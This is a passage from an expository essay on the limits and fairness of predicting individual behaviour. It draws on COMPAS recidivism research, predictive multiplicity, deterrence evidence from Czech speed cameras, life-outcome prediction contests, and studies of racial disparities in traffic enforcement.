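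Both sides could find support in the proof. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* presented it as the most far-reaching criticism yet of such tools, and quoted the computer scientist Nathan Srebro, who said that equal precision leaves one group "paying the price for the uncertainty". Northpointe declined to comment, but the proof also helps the company. Any imperfect tool with equal precision would have shown a gap in error rates, so the gap alone is not evidence of a defect specific to COMPAS. Kleinberg and colleagues made no recommendation.

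How the score is used gives some reason to prefer one test over the other. Chouldechova shows that if a flag adds a fixed amount to a sentence, the groups' average sentences among people who do not reoffend differ by that amount multiplied by the gap in false-positive rates. With the Broward figures, a flag that added ten months would lengthen the average sentence of Black defendants who do not reoffend by about two months more than that of their white counterparts. ProPublica's measure therefore tracks the harm more closely when a flag brings a penalty. If a flag brought an offer of help, the same gap would matter much less. Both measures also assume that the recorded outcomes are accurate, and Chouldechova warns that they may mislead if the police catch offenders in one group more often than in the other.

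### Equally accurate models that flag different people

Fairness tests compare groups. An individual driver has a further complaint if another model, just as accurate, would have left her alone.

Equally accurate models can make different predictions about the same person, which Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) call predictive multiplicity. Their paper, *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, gives a small example with four models and 100 people in four groups of 25. Each model is wrong about a different group and right about the other three, so all four are 75% accurate. Any two models disagree about 50 people, and for all 100 the prediction depends on which model the developer happens to choose. More data of the same kind would not make any one model more accurate than the others.

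The share of people on whom two models can disagree depends on how often the models are wrong, because whenever two yes-or-no predictions differ, one of them must be wrong. Two models that are each wrong about 5% of people can disagree about at most 10% of them. If each is wrong about a third, they can disagree about up to two-thirds. Error rates for crime predictions tend to be closer to a third, so the choice of model can change the prediction for many people.

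Marx and colleagues measured the effect on the COMPAS data from Broward County. They found the linear model with the fewest errors, which misclassified 33% of people, and compared it with others whose error rate was at most one percentage point higher. One of these models reversed 17% of the best model's predictions. For 44% of people, at least one of them gave a different prediction from the best model. Across eight American datasets on reoffending and missed court dates, the share of people with such conflicting predictions ranged from 4% to 53%. For predictions of violent crime in Broward County, it was 73% among Black defendants and 37% among white defendants.

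The rival models also supported different explanations of a defendant's score. In the best model, being 25 or younger added half a point. In another model with the same error rate, it added more than ten points, about as much as a record of five or more prior offences. A young man who asked why he was rated high-risk could have received either explanation, depending on the model used. Choosing the fairest of the near-equal models did not narrow them to one, because 102 remained almost equally accurate and almost equally fair.

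Those figures come from a deliberate search for disagreement, and ordinary practice may produce less of it. When Marx and colleagues varied the settings of standard software instead, 10% of people were affected rather than 44%. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, also found more agreement. They built 78 models of similar accuracy and fairness from records of prisoners in Catalonia, where prisons have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. Two models picked at random agreed about a prisoner 91% of the time, even though they weighted the features very differently, and nearly 70% of prisoners got the same prediction from all 78. Singh and Castillo suggest that they may have increased agreement by requiring every model to have similar error rates across groups and to lower a prisoner's score for progress in rehabilitation.

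For about three prisoners in ten, the prediction still depended on which model was used. Most of them were close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused, so the system flags someone only if every model does. Among people released in 2019, this rule wrongly flagged 28% of those who did not return to prison, compared with 43% for single models of the same type. It missed 31% of those who did return, compared with 17%. A traffic authority could adopt the same rule for stops, but it would also miss more offenders.

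Reporting a percentage instead of a yes or no does not remove the difficulty. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) shows that models that perform almost equally well can also give the same person substantially different risk estimates. The paper measures these differences, which are an instance of the reference-class problem.

### Targeting and total offending

The analysis so far has assumed a fixed number of offenders, but in practice drivers respond to enforcement. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argued in *Against Prediction* (2007) that accurate targeting can therefore increase crime. When police shift their attention to a group that offends more, they deter some of its members, but everyone else becomes less likely to be caught. If the targeted group responds less to enforcement than other people do, offending can rise more outside the group than it falls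 within it.

Suppose a town has 5,000 young drivers and 5,000 older ones, and the police check 10% of each group. At that rate, 2,000 young drivers and 1,000 older ones speed. The police then move half of the older drivers' checks to the young, so that they check 15% of young drivers and 5% of older ones. In the first version of this example, each percentage point added persuades 20 young drivers to stop speeding, and each point removed leads 60 older drivers to start. In the second version, each point added persuades 60 young drivers to stop, and each point removed leads 20 older drivers to start.

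| | Young speeders | Older speeders | Total speeders | Tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal checks | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Targeted checks, young drivers respond less | 1,900 | 1,300 | 3,200 | 350 |
| Targeted checks, young drivers respond more | 1,700 | 1,100 | 2,800 | 310 |

Targeting raises the number of tickets in both versions, but in the first it also increases speeding. The police could not tell from their own results which version applied. In both, a check on a young driver is still more likely to find an offence than a check on an older one, which looks like a reason to target young drivers even more.

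Economists can reply that a group with more offenders also has more people to deter. If a 50% change in checks changed speeding by 15% in both groups, targeting would stop 300 young drivers from speeding and lead 150 older ones to start, and the total number of speeders would fall to 2,850. For targeting to backfire here, the percentage change in speeding among young drivers would have to be less than half that among older drivers. Targeting therefore backfires only if the targeted group's response is weak enough to outweigh its higher rate of offending. Judging this requires knowing how many offences one more check would prevent in each group, and a model that predicts who will offend does not estimate this.

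Harcourt's condition is plausible, because whatever makes a group offend more may also make it harder to deter. People with poor prospects of legal work, for instance, may have less to gain by obeying the law. But whether the condition holds is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between offences such as speeding and burglary.

The economic approach can also count against using group statistics. *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) models a court that wants to minimise crime and sees imperfect evidence about each person. People decide whether to offend by weighing the gain against the risk of punishment, and their alternatives to crime differ by group. If behaviour were fixed, the court would make the fewest mistakes by convicting anyone whose probability of guilt passed a common threshold, which means accepting weaker evidence against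 members of a high-crime group. When people respond to the rule, however, the court minimises crime by requiring equally strong evidence against everyone. This is because people can't change their group membership by obeying the law, which is also the reason Enoch and colleagues give against statistical evidence.

In this model, the rule that reduces crime most also gives both groups equal false-positive and false-negative rates, so it meets ProPublica's measure of fairness. This also holds when police inspect one group more than the other in order to make more arrests, provided that the error rates count only people whom the police inspected. The result requires evidence of roughly equal quality for both groups. If the cameras on one district's roads were less reliable, the court would have to choose between equal error rates and less speeding.

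Deterrence also offers a way around the impossibility proof, because the proof takes base rates as given and penalties can change them. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, describe a system that first equalises the error rates, partly by randomising some decisions, and then adjusts the penalties until both groups offend equally often, which makes precision equal too. However, the authority may have to fine members of one group more than members of the other for the same decision. Fines that rise with income already work somewhat like this, but setting different speeding fines by race or postcode would remove unequal precision only by introducing unfair penalties.

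Acting on predictions also makes their accuracy harder to measure. If the traffic authority wrote to the 11,400 flagged drivers in the first example and half of the dangerous ones slowed down, precision would fall from 14% to 7% because the letters had worked. In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin discuss a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients had done well only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had trusted the score and sent them home, that decision would have made the score wrong. Zezulka and Genin conclude that officials instead need predictions of what would happen to a person under each available decision.

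### How drivers respond to a ticket

The Říčany cameras give unusually direct evidence on deterrence because they record every passing car, not only speeding ones. They measure average speed over several hundred metres, so a driver gains little by braking at the camera. Dušek and Traxler followed individual cars through 26 million rides between 2014 and 2018, when the authority issued 56,000 tickets. Most were for 900 Czech crowns, or about $40.

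After a ticket arrived, the same car was immediately and lastingly 34% to 44% less likely to speed, and its average speed fell by 3%. An early draft of the research, *Experience with Punishment and Specific Deterrence* (2015), also compares drivers just above the authority's tolerance of 14 km/h with drivers just below it. The authority never published this tolerance, so the two groups should be much alike except that only the first is fined. This comparison also suggests that the effect comes from the ticket itself rather than from a difference between careful and careless drivers.

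Dušek and Traxler surveyed economists and criminologists, who predicted that prompt tickets would reduce speeding more than late ones, but the researchers found no reliable difference in how much drivers slowed down. They had the town's software randomly process 11,250 of the tickets either within about four days of the offence or after two to four weeks. They also studied an earlier backlog that had delayed some tickets by up to three months. They suggest that drivers learn from any ticket that speeding on that road is punished. Drivers who received late tickets did slow down later, and delays of a month or more cut the share of fines paid on time by 7% to 9%.

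These results suggest that many drivers belong to Greene's grudgingly compliant group, since a $40 fine would not have reduced speeding by a third or more if few drivers cared about being caught.

The Říčany results do not settle the dispute over Harcourt's argument. The reductions are averages across the cars that got tickets, while his argument depends on how the response differs between the people a model would target and everyone else. The results also measure how drivers behave after their own fines, not how other drivers react when the police check them more or less often. They do show that a cheap penalty for a measured offence can change behaviour for a long time without anyone predicting who will speed.

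## Tests of how well individual behaviour can be predicted

Most examples so far have used assumed values for a model's recall and false-positive rate. Researchers measure the real values by testing the model on people whose outcomes they know but whose records they did not use to train it.

### How to test a prediction

A flexible model can fit its training records almost perfectly by picking up coincidences. If three drivers of green vans on one street happened to get tickets, the model may rate green vans on that street as risky, which won't help it predict later tickets. In a held-out test, the developer sets aside part of the records, often 30%, trains the model on the rest, and scores it on the part set aside. Trying a thousand models on the held-out records and reporting the best result would overstate that model's accuracy, because part of its score would be due to luck. Cantrell,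 Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, avoid this by choosing the best model on one part of their data and testing it on another.

The result also needs a benchmark. Weather forecasters compare a forecast with the assumption that tomorrow will be like today, and call the improvement "skill". For a model of speeding tickets, a natural benchmark is the number of tickets each driver got last year. A model that predicts no better than that count has no skill, even if it is accurate.

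Overall accuracy is a poor measure when most people have the same outcome, as in the hypothetical town where flagging nobody was right 95% of the time. Singh and Castillo tested RisCanvi, the risk tool used in Catalan prisons, on 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% returned to prison. RisCanvi classified 71.5% of the whole group correctly, but predicting that nobody would return would have been right for 71%. RisCanvi missed 84% of those who returned and wrongly flagged just 5% of those who didn't. Singh and Castillo's own models missed far fewer of those who returned, but classified only about 65% of people correctly because they raised many more false alarms.

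Many studies therefore report the AUC, or "area under the curve", which does not depend on a threshold. The AUC is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen person who reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. It measures only ranking, so a model with a high AUC could still give everyone twice the correct probability. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found that very few studies of risk tools report calibration, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match the actual rates.

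### The Fragile Families Challenge

In 2017 a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge tested how well researchers could predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds and their households, including school grades, eviction and material hardship. The data came from a survey that had followed more than 4,200 families in large American cities since the children's births. Contestants received 12,942 features recorded up to age nine, along with the age-15 outcomes for 2,121 families, and had to predict the outcomes for other families. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that 160 teams took part.

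*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best prediction of children's grades had an R² of 0.19. R² measures how much smaller a model's squared errors are than those from predicting the average grade for every child, where 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect prediction. At 0.19, the typical error was only about a tenth smaller than when predicting the average. The other five outcomes tested were also hard to predict, and the winning models only modestly outperformed a linear regression on four variables chosen by an expert.

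The contest shows that rich data and machine learning do not guarantee good predictions. It is weaker evidence about how well offending can be predicted, because predicting grades six years ahead differs from predicting an arrest next year, and 2,121 families is a small sample for nearly 13,000 features.

### COMPAS, lay people and two features

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared the COMPAS risk tool with people who had little or no experience of criminal justice. They recruited 400 people online and gave each one short descriptions of 50 defendants from Broward County. The descriptions listed sex, age, current charge, and numbers of adult and juvenile offences. The participants correctly predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years about 62% of the time, and COMPAS did so 65% of the time.

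A simple linear rule using only two features also did nearly as well as COMPAS. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) identifies the two features as age and number of prior convictions. Dressel and Farid contrasted these with COMPAS's 137 features. Equivant, which makes COMPAS, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items describe a defendant's needs and are not used to predict risk. If so, COMPAS is simpler than the comparison implied, but the two-feature rule still does nearly as well.

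Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. It showed them only a few facts, most of them useful. It told them after every guess whether they had been right, which a judge seldom learns quickly, if at all. And nearly half of the defendants were rearrested, so participants did not have to adjust to a rare outcome. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 participants and varied all three conditions. These are their results for accuracy on the Broward data, with the score of a rule that predicts no rearrests added for comparison:

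| | Any rearrest (base rate 48%) | Rearrest for violence (base rate 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| People told after each guess if they were right | 64% | 83% |
| People not told | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Lin and colleagues' own regression | 68% | 89% |
| Predicting that nobody is rearrested | 52% | 89% |

The left-hand column reproduces the original result. In the right-hand column, people did much worse than the algorithms, especially without feedback, because they overestimated the risk even though the researchers repeatedly told them the base rate. But neither algorithm was more accurate than predicting that nobody would be rearrested for violence.

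Algorithms have a clearer advantage when the task is to rank people by risk. In data from a south-western state, where 9% of people returned to prison, participants without feedback saw ten additional facts about each person, such as employment and drug use. The half of the group they considered riskiest contained 58% of those who returned, little better than the 50% expected by chance. The riskiest half contained 74% when ranked by an established risk checklist and 80% when ranked by Lin and colleagues' regression. The extra information improved the regression's ranking but hardly improved the participants'.

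Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested these results. But the two experiments are compatible on the main points. People can match an algorithm when they get constant feedback and a few strong features contain most of the information, and they do worse than the algorithm when the information is messier or the outcome is rare. Neither experiment shows that an algorithm has to be complicated to do well, since the regressions that beat people were simple.

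### A contest to forecast rearrest

In 2021 the National Institute of Justice offered prizes for forecasting which parolees in Georgia would be arrested again in their first, second and third years on parole (White, Applegarth and colleagues, 2022, *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*). Entrants trained their models on data on more than 18,000 people and made forecasts for 7,807 others. The judges used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for an arrest and 0 for none. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% for everyone scores 0.25.

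According to the National Institute of Justice, the winners did substantially better than that and better than "naive" forecasts from race, age and sex. The institute credits both more advanced methods and additional data, but the comparison cannot show how much each contributed, because the naive forecasts did not use criminal records. A rule based on age and past arrests would have been a more demanding benchmark.

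Forecasts also improved from year to year, partly because the arrest rate fell. Among men in the test data, 31% were arrested in the first year, 25% of those remaining in the second and 21% in the third. Forecasting each year's base rate for every man would have improved the score from about 0.21 to 0.19 and then 0.16. From the second round, entrants also received records of each person's conduct on parole, averaged over all three years. A forecast for the second year could therefore draw on events in the third, which a parole officer could not know.

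The top entries were so close that the rankings often depended on the fourth decimal place, according to *Variance of leaderboard metrics for competitions*, a review of the results by Wheeler, an entrant. Such small gaps suggest that the best teams had extracted about as much from these records as their various methods allowed.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Tools for predicting rearrest still perform at about the same level. The best reach nearly 70% accuracy, according to Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, a report on a British workshop. They give neither a test nor a base rate for this figure, so it is a rough guide at most. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a model trained on 70% of more than 110,000 Pennsylvania records predicted rearrest within three years with 67% accuracy on a selected set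 of cases.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS, with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. They report mixed evidence on whether machine learning predicts better than older statistical methods. One possible reason is that there are usually few inputs, such as age, criminal history and employment, which leaves few complex patterns to find. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, another review, also found that logistic regression, a standard statistical method, performed about as well as more complex algorithms.

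These figures mostly come from established methods applied to short lists of features. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested whether much more data or newer methods would improve predictions of other aspects of people's lives.

Cantrell and colleagues returned to the Fragile Families survey and trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes at age 15. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the selected model did no better than guessing the average. The median improvement in R² over a regression on a single feature was 0.01, and only 0.06 among the most predictable tenth of outcomes. For example, the models predicted a teenager's body mass index with an R² of 0.59, but one feature alone gave 0.58.

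*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams could use official registers covering about 6 million people, with data on family, income, work, housing and social networks. The best register model identified 64% of those who had a child, and 55% of the people it flagged had one. The base rate was 15%, so the flags were very informative, even though almost half of them were wrong.

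Here the additional data and methods did improve the predictions. The contest scored models by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The best register model scored 0.59, compared with 0.19 for a regression on a few basic facts such as age, education and existing children. So the gains are not as small for every outcome as they were in the Fragile Families data.

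A much smaller survey produced better predictions than the registers. The best survey model, trained on about 1,000 people with known outcomes, had a precision of 91% and a recall of 66%, for an F1 of 0.76. Births were more common in the survey sample, which raises the score, but the survey model also did better when Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people. Much of its advantage came from asking people whether and when they intended to have children. A regression on that answer alone had an F1 of 0.64. Ben the policeman relied on the same kind of information when Algy told him that he was going to speed, but few drivers would tell a traffic authority that they intended to speed.

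Language models did not win the 2024 contest. One team turned the registers into written life histories and trained a large language model on them, and another trained a similar kind of network on coded sequences of life events. Both scored 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 of an established method that combines many decision trees. Researchers have since developed newer methods. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, adapted a language model with 24 billion parameters to forecast life outcomes from surveys, so that knowledge from its general training could compensate for the small number of people surveyed. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) applies language models to official records in a similar way. Cantrell and colleagues did not test such methods and say that some of them might predict better. Newer models could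 therefore exceed the scores that contestants achieved in 2017 and 2024 with the data they had.

### Missing information and chance

Whether better models can improve much depends on why the present ones fail. Lundberg and colleagues divide the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts. Let *X* be a person's features, *Y* the outcome and *f*(*X*) the model's prediction:

E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f*(*X*) − E[*Y* | *X*])²]

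The first term, which Lundberg and colleagues call irreducible error, is the variation in outcomes among drivers who match on every recorded feature. No model that uses only these features can remove it. The second term, learning error, arises because the model estimates the average outcome for each group of matching drivers imperfectly. Data on more drivers or a better method can reduce it.

Irreducible error includes the effects of anything the records omit, not only chance. If the records omit that a driver works night shifts and hurries home on empty roads, the effect of those shifts counts as irreducible error until someone adds that feature. But each new feature leaves fewer drivers in each group, which is the reference-class problem again, so adding features to reduce irreducible error can increase the error that comes from small groups.

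To find out what the Fragile Families models had missed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families. Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had moved to the basement, where he played video games during lessons. His mother ended the arrangement and his grades recovered. A survey at age nine could not have recorded these events because they had not happened yet. Lola did better than predicted, with an average of 3.75 instead of 3.04. When she was small, an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning, which a survey could have recorded but did not. The interviews did not suggest a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

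Sivak and colleagues estimated part of the role of chance by simulating a population in which age, partnership and a fixed intention determined who tried to have a child. Chance determined when a couple conceived, whether the pregnancy lasted and whether contraception failed. A model given all three facts about every simulated person scored between 0.88 and 0.96 on the register version of the task, depending on how many simulated births resulted from failed contraception. The best model on the real data scored 0.59, so these chance events explain only a small part of its errors.

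More data of the same kind would probably not eliminate the prediction errors. The register model gained little from training on more than about 100,000 people, and combining the leading models did not help. All of the top five models missed the same 21% of people who had a child. The remaining explanations are missing information and other kinds of chance, such as meeting a partner or losing a job, but the study cannot show how much each contributes.

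The accuracy of a speeding prediction depends on the length of the forecast. A model that predicts a driver's speeding over a whole year cannot account for the morning when she oversleeps before a job interview. Predicting the next minute from her current speed could be far more accurate, but by then the authority is close to measuring the offence.

### Speeding, crashes and past violations

A model of dangerous driving could predict speeding, speeding tickets or crashes. Speeding is common and follows largely from the driver's own choices. A ticket also depends on whether a camera or an officer was there. A crash is much rarer and depends more on chance, because it may be caused by ice or another driver's mistake.

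Suppose a model predicted which drivers will get a ticket about as well as a typical tool predicts rearrest, with an AUC of 0.70. If the scores of ticketed and unticketed drivers follow bell curves of equal width, and the authority accepts a false-positive rate of 10%, the model would flag about 29% of the drivers who will get a ticket. In the hypothetical town of 10,000, it would flag 147 of the 500 drivers who will get a ticket and 950 who will not. Its precision would be 13%, compared with a base rate of 5%, so 87% of the flagged drivers would get no ticket.

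The choice of features could matter more than the choice of algorithm. In the Dutch survey, a regression on basic personal facts had an F1 of 0.25, compared with 0.64 for stated intentions. Age and criminal record were enough to match COMPAS. By analogy, a driver's past speeding should predict her future speeding better than her postcode does, though only a held-out test on drivers could confirm this. The most detailed data come from telematics, in which a device in the car or a phone app records speed, braking and the time of each journey. Insurers can use these records to estimate the risk of a crash. A traffic authority with a reliable record of speed on a known road could identify speeding without a prediction.

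Past tickets are a cruder record, and a single ticket may be bad luck. If 10,000 drivers were all equally likely to be caught, with a 5% chance each year, about 25 of them would still get tickets two years in a row. The authority can look for real differences between drivers by checking whether the actual number is much higher. Even then, the repeat offenders may include people who drive long distances past many cameras, so a fair comparison has to allow for how far each person drives.

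Licence points are a simple prediction rule of this kind, although they also punish and deter. In Great Britain, a speeding conviction usually adds three to six points, and a driver who reaches 12 within three years normally loses her licence for at least six months. At three points an offence, she would need four convictions to reach 12. Fewer than one of the 10,000 equally risky drivers would be expected to do so by chance alone. A driver can check her own total and could contest each offence that added points to it.

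The number of offences a driver has committed can be a poor guide to what she will do next, because the penalty may already have changed her behaviour, as tickets did for many drivers in Říčany. There is therefore a stronger case for further action against someone who keeps getting tickets despite earlier fines than against someone with a single recent ticket.

Some American laws now let the authorities limit such a driver's speed instead of taking away her licence. A speed limiter uses the car's location to look up the speed limit and stops the car from going much faster. A Virginia law passed in 2025 allows courts to order one for certain reckless drivers from July 2026, and Washington State passed a similar law that year, to begin in 2029. A wrong prediction does less harm when the penalty is a limiter, because a driver who would have kept to the limit anyway bears the expense and inconvenience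 of the device but can still drive to work.

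## Tickets, arrests and proxies for race in the training data

A held-out test checks a model against more records of the same kind as its training data, so it cannot expose an error that runs through all of them. If police ticket some drivers more readily than others at the same speed, a model trained on tickets will reproduce that pattern and will seem accurate when tested on other tickets. To find the error, researchers need speed records that did not come from the police.

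### Drivers at the same speed

The ride-hailing company Lyft has such a record, because its drivers must run a phone app that reports their location. Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding*, studied 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida. They calculated speeds from locations recorded ten seconds apart and analysed about 19.4 million readings. They then used licence numbers and times to match drivers to police records of speeding tickets. For each ticket, they searched the minutes before the stop for the reading that had probably prompted it, giving priority to readings on a road with the speed limit the officer had noted, then to the fastest, then to the closest in time.

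Minority drivers were 24% to 33% more likely to get a ticket than white drivers travelling at the same speed, and paid 23% to 34% more in fines. The comparison also holds place and time constant, according to *High-Frequency Location Data Show That Race Affects the Likelihood of Being Stopped*, an earlier summary by the same team (List, Brandon and colleagues, 2023).

Aggarwal and colleagues found that minority and white drivers had similar rates of accidents and repeat speeding. A difference in either rate could have given officers a reason to treat the groups differently, so they infer that at least some officers act out of animus. This inference is less certain than the disparity itself because it depends on ruling out every other explanation. The sample included only about 1,400 tickets, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than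 white counterparts* (2025), and Lyft drivers have an incentive to drive carefully. They rarely sped by much, so even the largest estimate of the disparity amounts to about one extra ticket in 28 years of full-time driving.

A small difference in ticketing rates can become a large difference in enforcement when an authority applies a cutoff to a model's scores. Suppose that two groups of 1,000 drivers speed equally often, but police ticket 100 drivers in the first group and 130 in the second. A calibrated model whose features distinguish the groups will give their members scores of about 10% and 13%. If the authority flags everyone above 12%, it will flag all of the second group and none of the first.

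Rules that count past tickets also magnify the difference. If tickets arrive at random and one group gets them at a 30% higher rate, its members are nearly three times as likely to get four in three years, because the extra 30% applies to each of the four. A points system like Britain's would then take away more of their licences for the same driving. List and colleagues make a similar point about research on crime, where records of reoffending reflect both how often people offend and how closely the police watch them.

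### Patrols in different places

An officer who treats every passing driver alike can still ticket only drivers on the road she is watching. In *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data*, Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) compared where people speed with where police stop them for it in ten American cities. They used data on about 25 million trips by 270,000 people whose phones or cars recorded their speed, and on nearly 800,000 speeding stops. They counted a driver as speeding at 15 km/h or more over the limit, and left out motorways.

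The share of driving time that people spent speeding was almost unrelated to a neighbourhood's racial make-up (the correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). But after adjustment for speeding, a police beat where 75% of residents were not white had on average about 20% more speeding stops than one where 75% were white.

That average hides large differences between cities. In Mesa, Arizona, Cai and colleagues' estimate implies nearly three times as many stops in the mostly non-white beat. In Houston, their main method implies about 45% fewer, but that result disappeared under a different statistical model. A second source of driving data gave broadly similar results, with a somewhat larger average gap. The drivers in the main sample had chosen to share their data with car insurers, as the researchers explained in Good Authority, so they may have been safer than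 most.

Much of the variation probably arises because police concentrate on a few areas. In each city, areas with 10% of the population accounted for 56% to 76% of the speeding stops. Choosing one stretch of road over another can therefore change the racial mix of the drivers police stop, whatever the reason for the choice. Cai and colleagues stress that their results do not imply intent to discriminate.

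A model would use this pattern largely regardless of its cause. In Mesa, a postcode would help to predict tickets because it indicates how many officers are nearby. The model would therefore score residents of heavily patrolled districts as more likely to speed, although they speed no more than anyone else.

### What cameras correct

Camera tickets might seem to be a cleaner label than officer tickets, because a camera photographs everyone who breaks the limit, regardless of race. *Man vs. Machine* studies speeding tickets in Lafayette, Louisiana, which used both cameras and officers. It uses the camera tickets to estimate who was speeding at a given place and time, and by how much. Drivers ticketed by officers were significantly more likely to be Black, and more likely to be women, than drivers ticketed by cameras.

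A larger comparison in Chicago had a similar result. In *The Racial Composition Of Road Users, Traffic Citations, And Police Stops*, Xu, Smart and colleagues (2024) estimated the race of road users from the home areas of mobile phones on about 46 million trips. The researchers wrote in the Chicago Defender's *Police stop more Black drivers, while speed cameras issue unbiased tickets* that the racial mix of speed-camera tickets was close to the mix of drivers on the road, but the mix of police stops was not. Where half of the drivers were Black, they made up 70% of the stops, according to Planetizen's *Study: Chicago Speed Cameras More Equitable Than Police*. However, speed cameras and police stops deal with different offences. Only 3% of Chicago's traffic stops were for speeding in the records that Cai and colleagues used, so the difference may come more from stops for things like broken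 lights than from how officers treat speeders. The Lafayette comparison is fairer because it compares speeding tickets with other speeding tickets.

ProPublica counted Chicago's camera tickets by the vehicle owner's home address. From 2015 to 2019, households in mostly Black postcodes received about four speed and red-light tickets each, more than twice as many as households in mostly white ones. The city had spread its cameras roughly evenly among Black, Latino and white neighbourhoods, but the roads differed. One speed camera in a mostly Black area, on a four-lane road beside a steel plant, issued 22,389 tickets in 2020 for speeds at least 11 mph over the limit. Another camera issued five in a whiter and richer area, on a two-lane road with crossings, a pedestrian island and the same 30 mph limit.

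These findings are compatible because Xu and colleagues compared the drivers ticketed on a given road with the people who drive there, while ProPublica examined who in the city ends up paying. Drivers slow down on narrow, busy streets without thinking about it, and Chicago's mostly Black neighbourhoods have fewer such streets. David Levinson, one of Xu's co-authors, also warned in the University of Sydney's *Black drivers in Chicago more likely to be stopped by police* (2024) that authorities may be biased in choosing camera sites.

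So cameras remove an officer's discretion, and each ticket records a real offence, but the number of tickets still depends on where a person drives. Two people with the same habits will build up different records if one commutes past the steel plant. An authority could partly correct for this by dividing each car's tickets by the number of times it passed a camera, which is possible in Říčany, where the cameras record every ride. This would not account for the width of the road. ProPublica's evidence is not a reason to remove Chicago's speed cameras, because researchers at the University of Illinois Chicago found that the cameras cut expected fatal and severe crashes by 15%, and Black Chicagoans die in crashes at twice the rate of white residents.

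### Features that reveal race

A postcode can act as a proxy for race on its own. Several features together can also predict race, even if each one predicts it poorly alone.

In a hypothetical town, drivers belong to two equally large groups. The authority's records omit the group but show whether a driver lives south of the river, whether her car is over ten years old and whether she drives mostly at night. Each of these is true of 70% of one group and 30% of the other, so guessing a driver's group from one feature gives the right answer 70% of the time. If the three features are unrelated within each group, going by the majority of them raises this to 78%. For the 37% of drivers whose features all point to the same group, the guess is right 93% of the time. With nine such features, the majority is right for 90% of all drivers.

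An auditor can measure how much a model's features reveal about race by training a second model to predict race from those features and testing it on people left out of its training data. The second model's AUC will be near 0.5 if the features reveal almost nothing about race, and near 1 if they reveal so much that deleting race from the data did almost nothing to hide it.

This test shows what a model could infer, which may be more than it uses. The auditor can also check how well the risk scores alone predict race, and whether a suspect feature still predicts the outcome among people of the same race. If living south of the river is associated with more tickets across the town but not within either racial group, the feature was only a proxy for race. If it predicts tickets within both groups, it carries other information, which could be about driving or, as in Mesa, about patrols. The auditor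 needs an independent measure of speed to tell these apart.

Because race is easy to infer, researchers can also estimate it when their data do not include it. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a model on drivers who had stated their race when they registered to vote, then used it to predict the race of others from their names, profile photographs, home areas and type of device. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not ask taxpayers for their race. To check its audits, it uses first name, surname and address to estimate the probability that a taxpayer belongs to each of six racial and ethnic categories, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA).

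### The dispute over criminal history

Criminal history is the most contested of these features, because it predicts rearrest well and also differs by race. In *Risk, Race, and Recidivism* (2016), Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp found that it accounted for most of the gap between Black and white offenders' scores on a risk tool used in the US federal system. Defenders of such tools find this reassuring because, in their view, the gap reflects differences in people's records, which a court may properly consider. Sam Corbett-Davies and others made a similar point about COMPAS, the tool at the centre of the dispute in Broward County. They argued that more Black defendants get high scores partly because more of them have prior arrests, which strongly predict reoffending.

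In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) reply that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested. If the police watch one group more closely, its members will have longer records and be rearrested more often. A long record then predicts rearrest accurately, partly because the same policing produced both.

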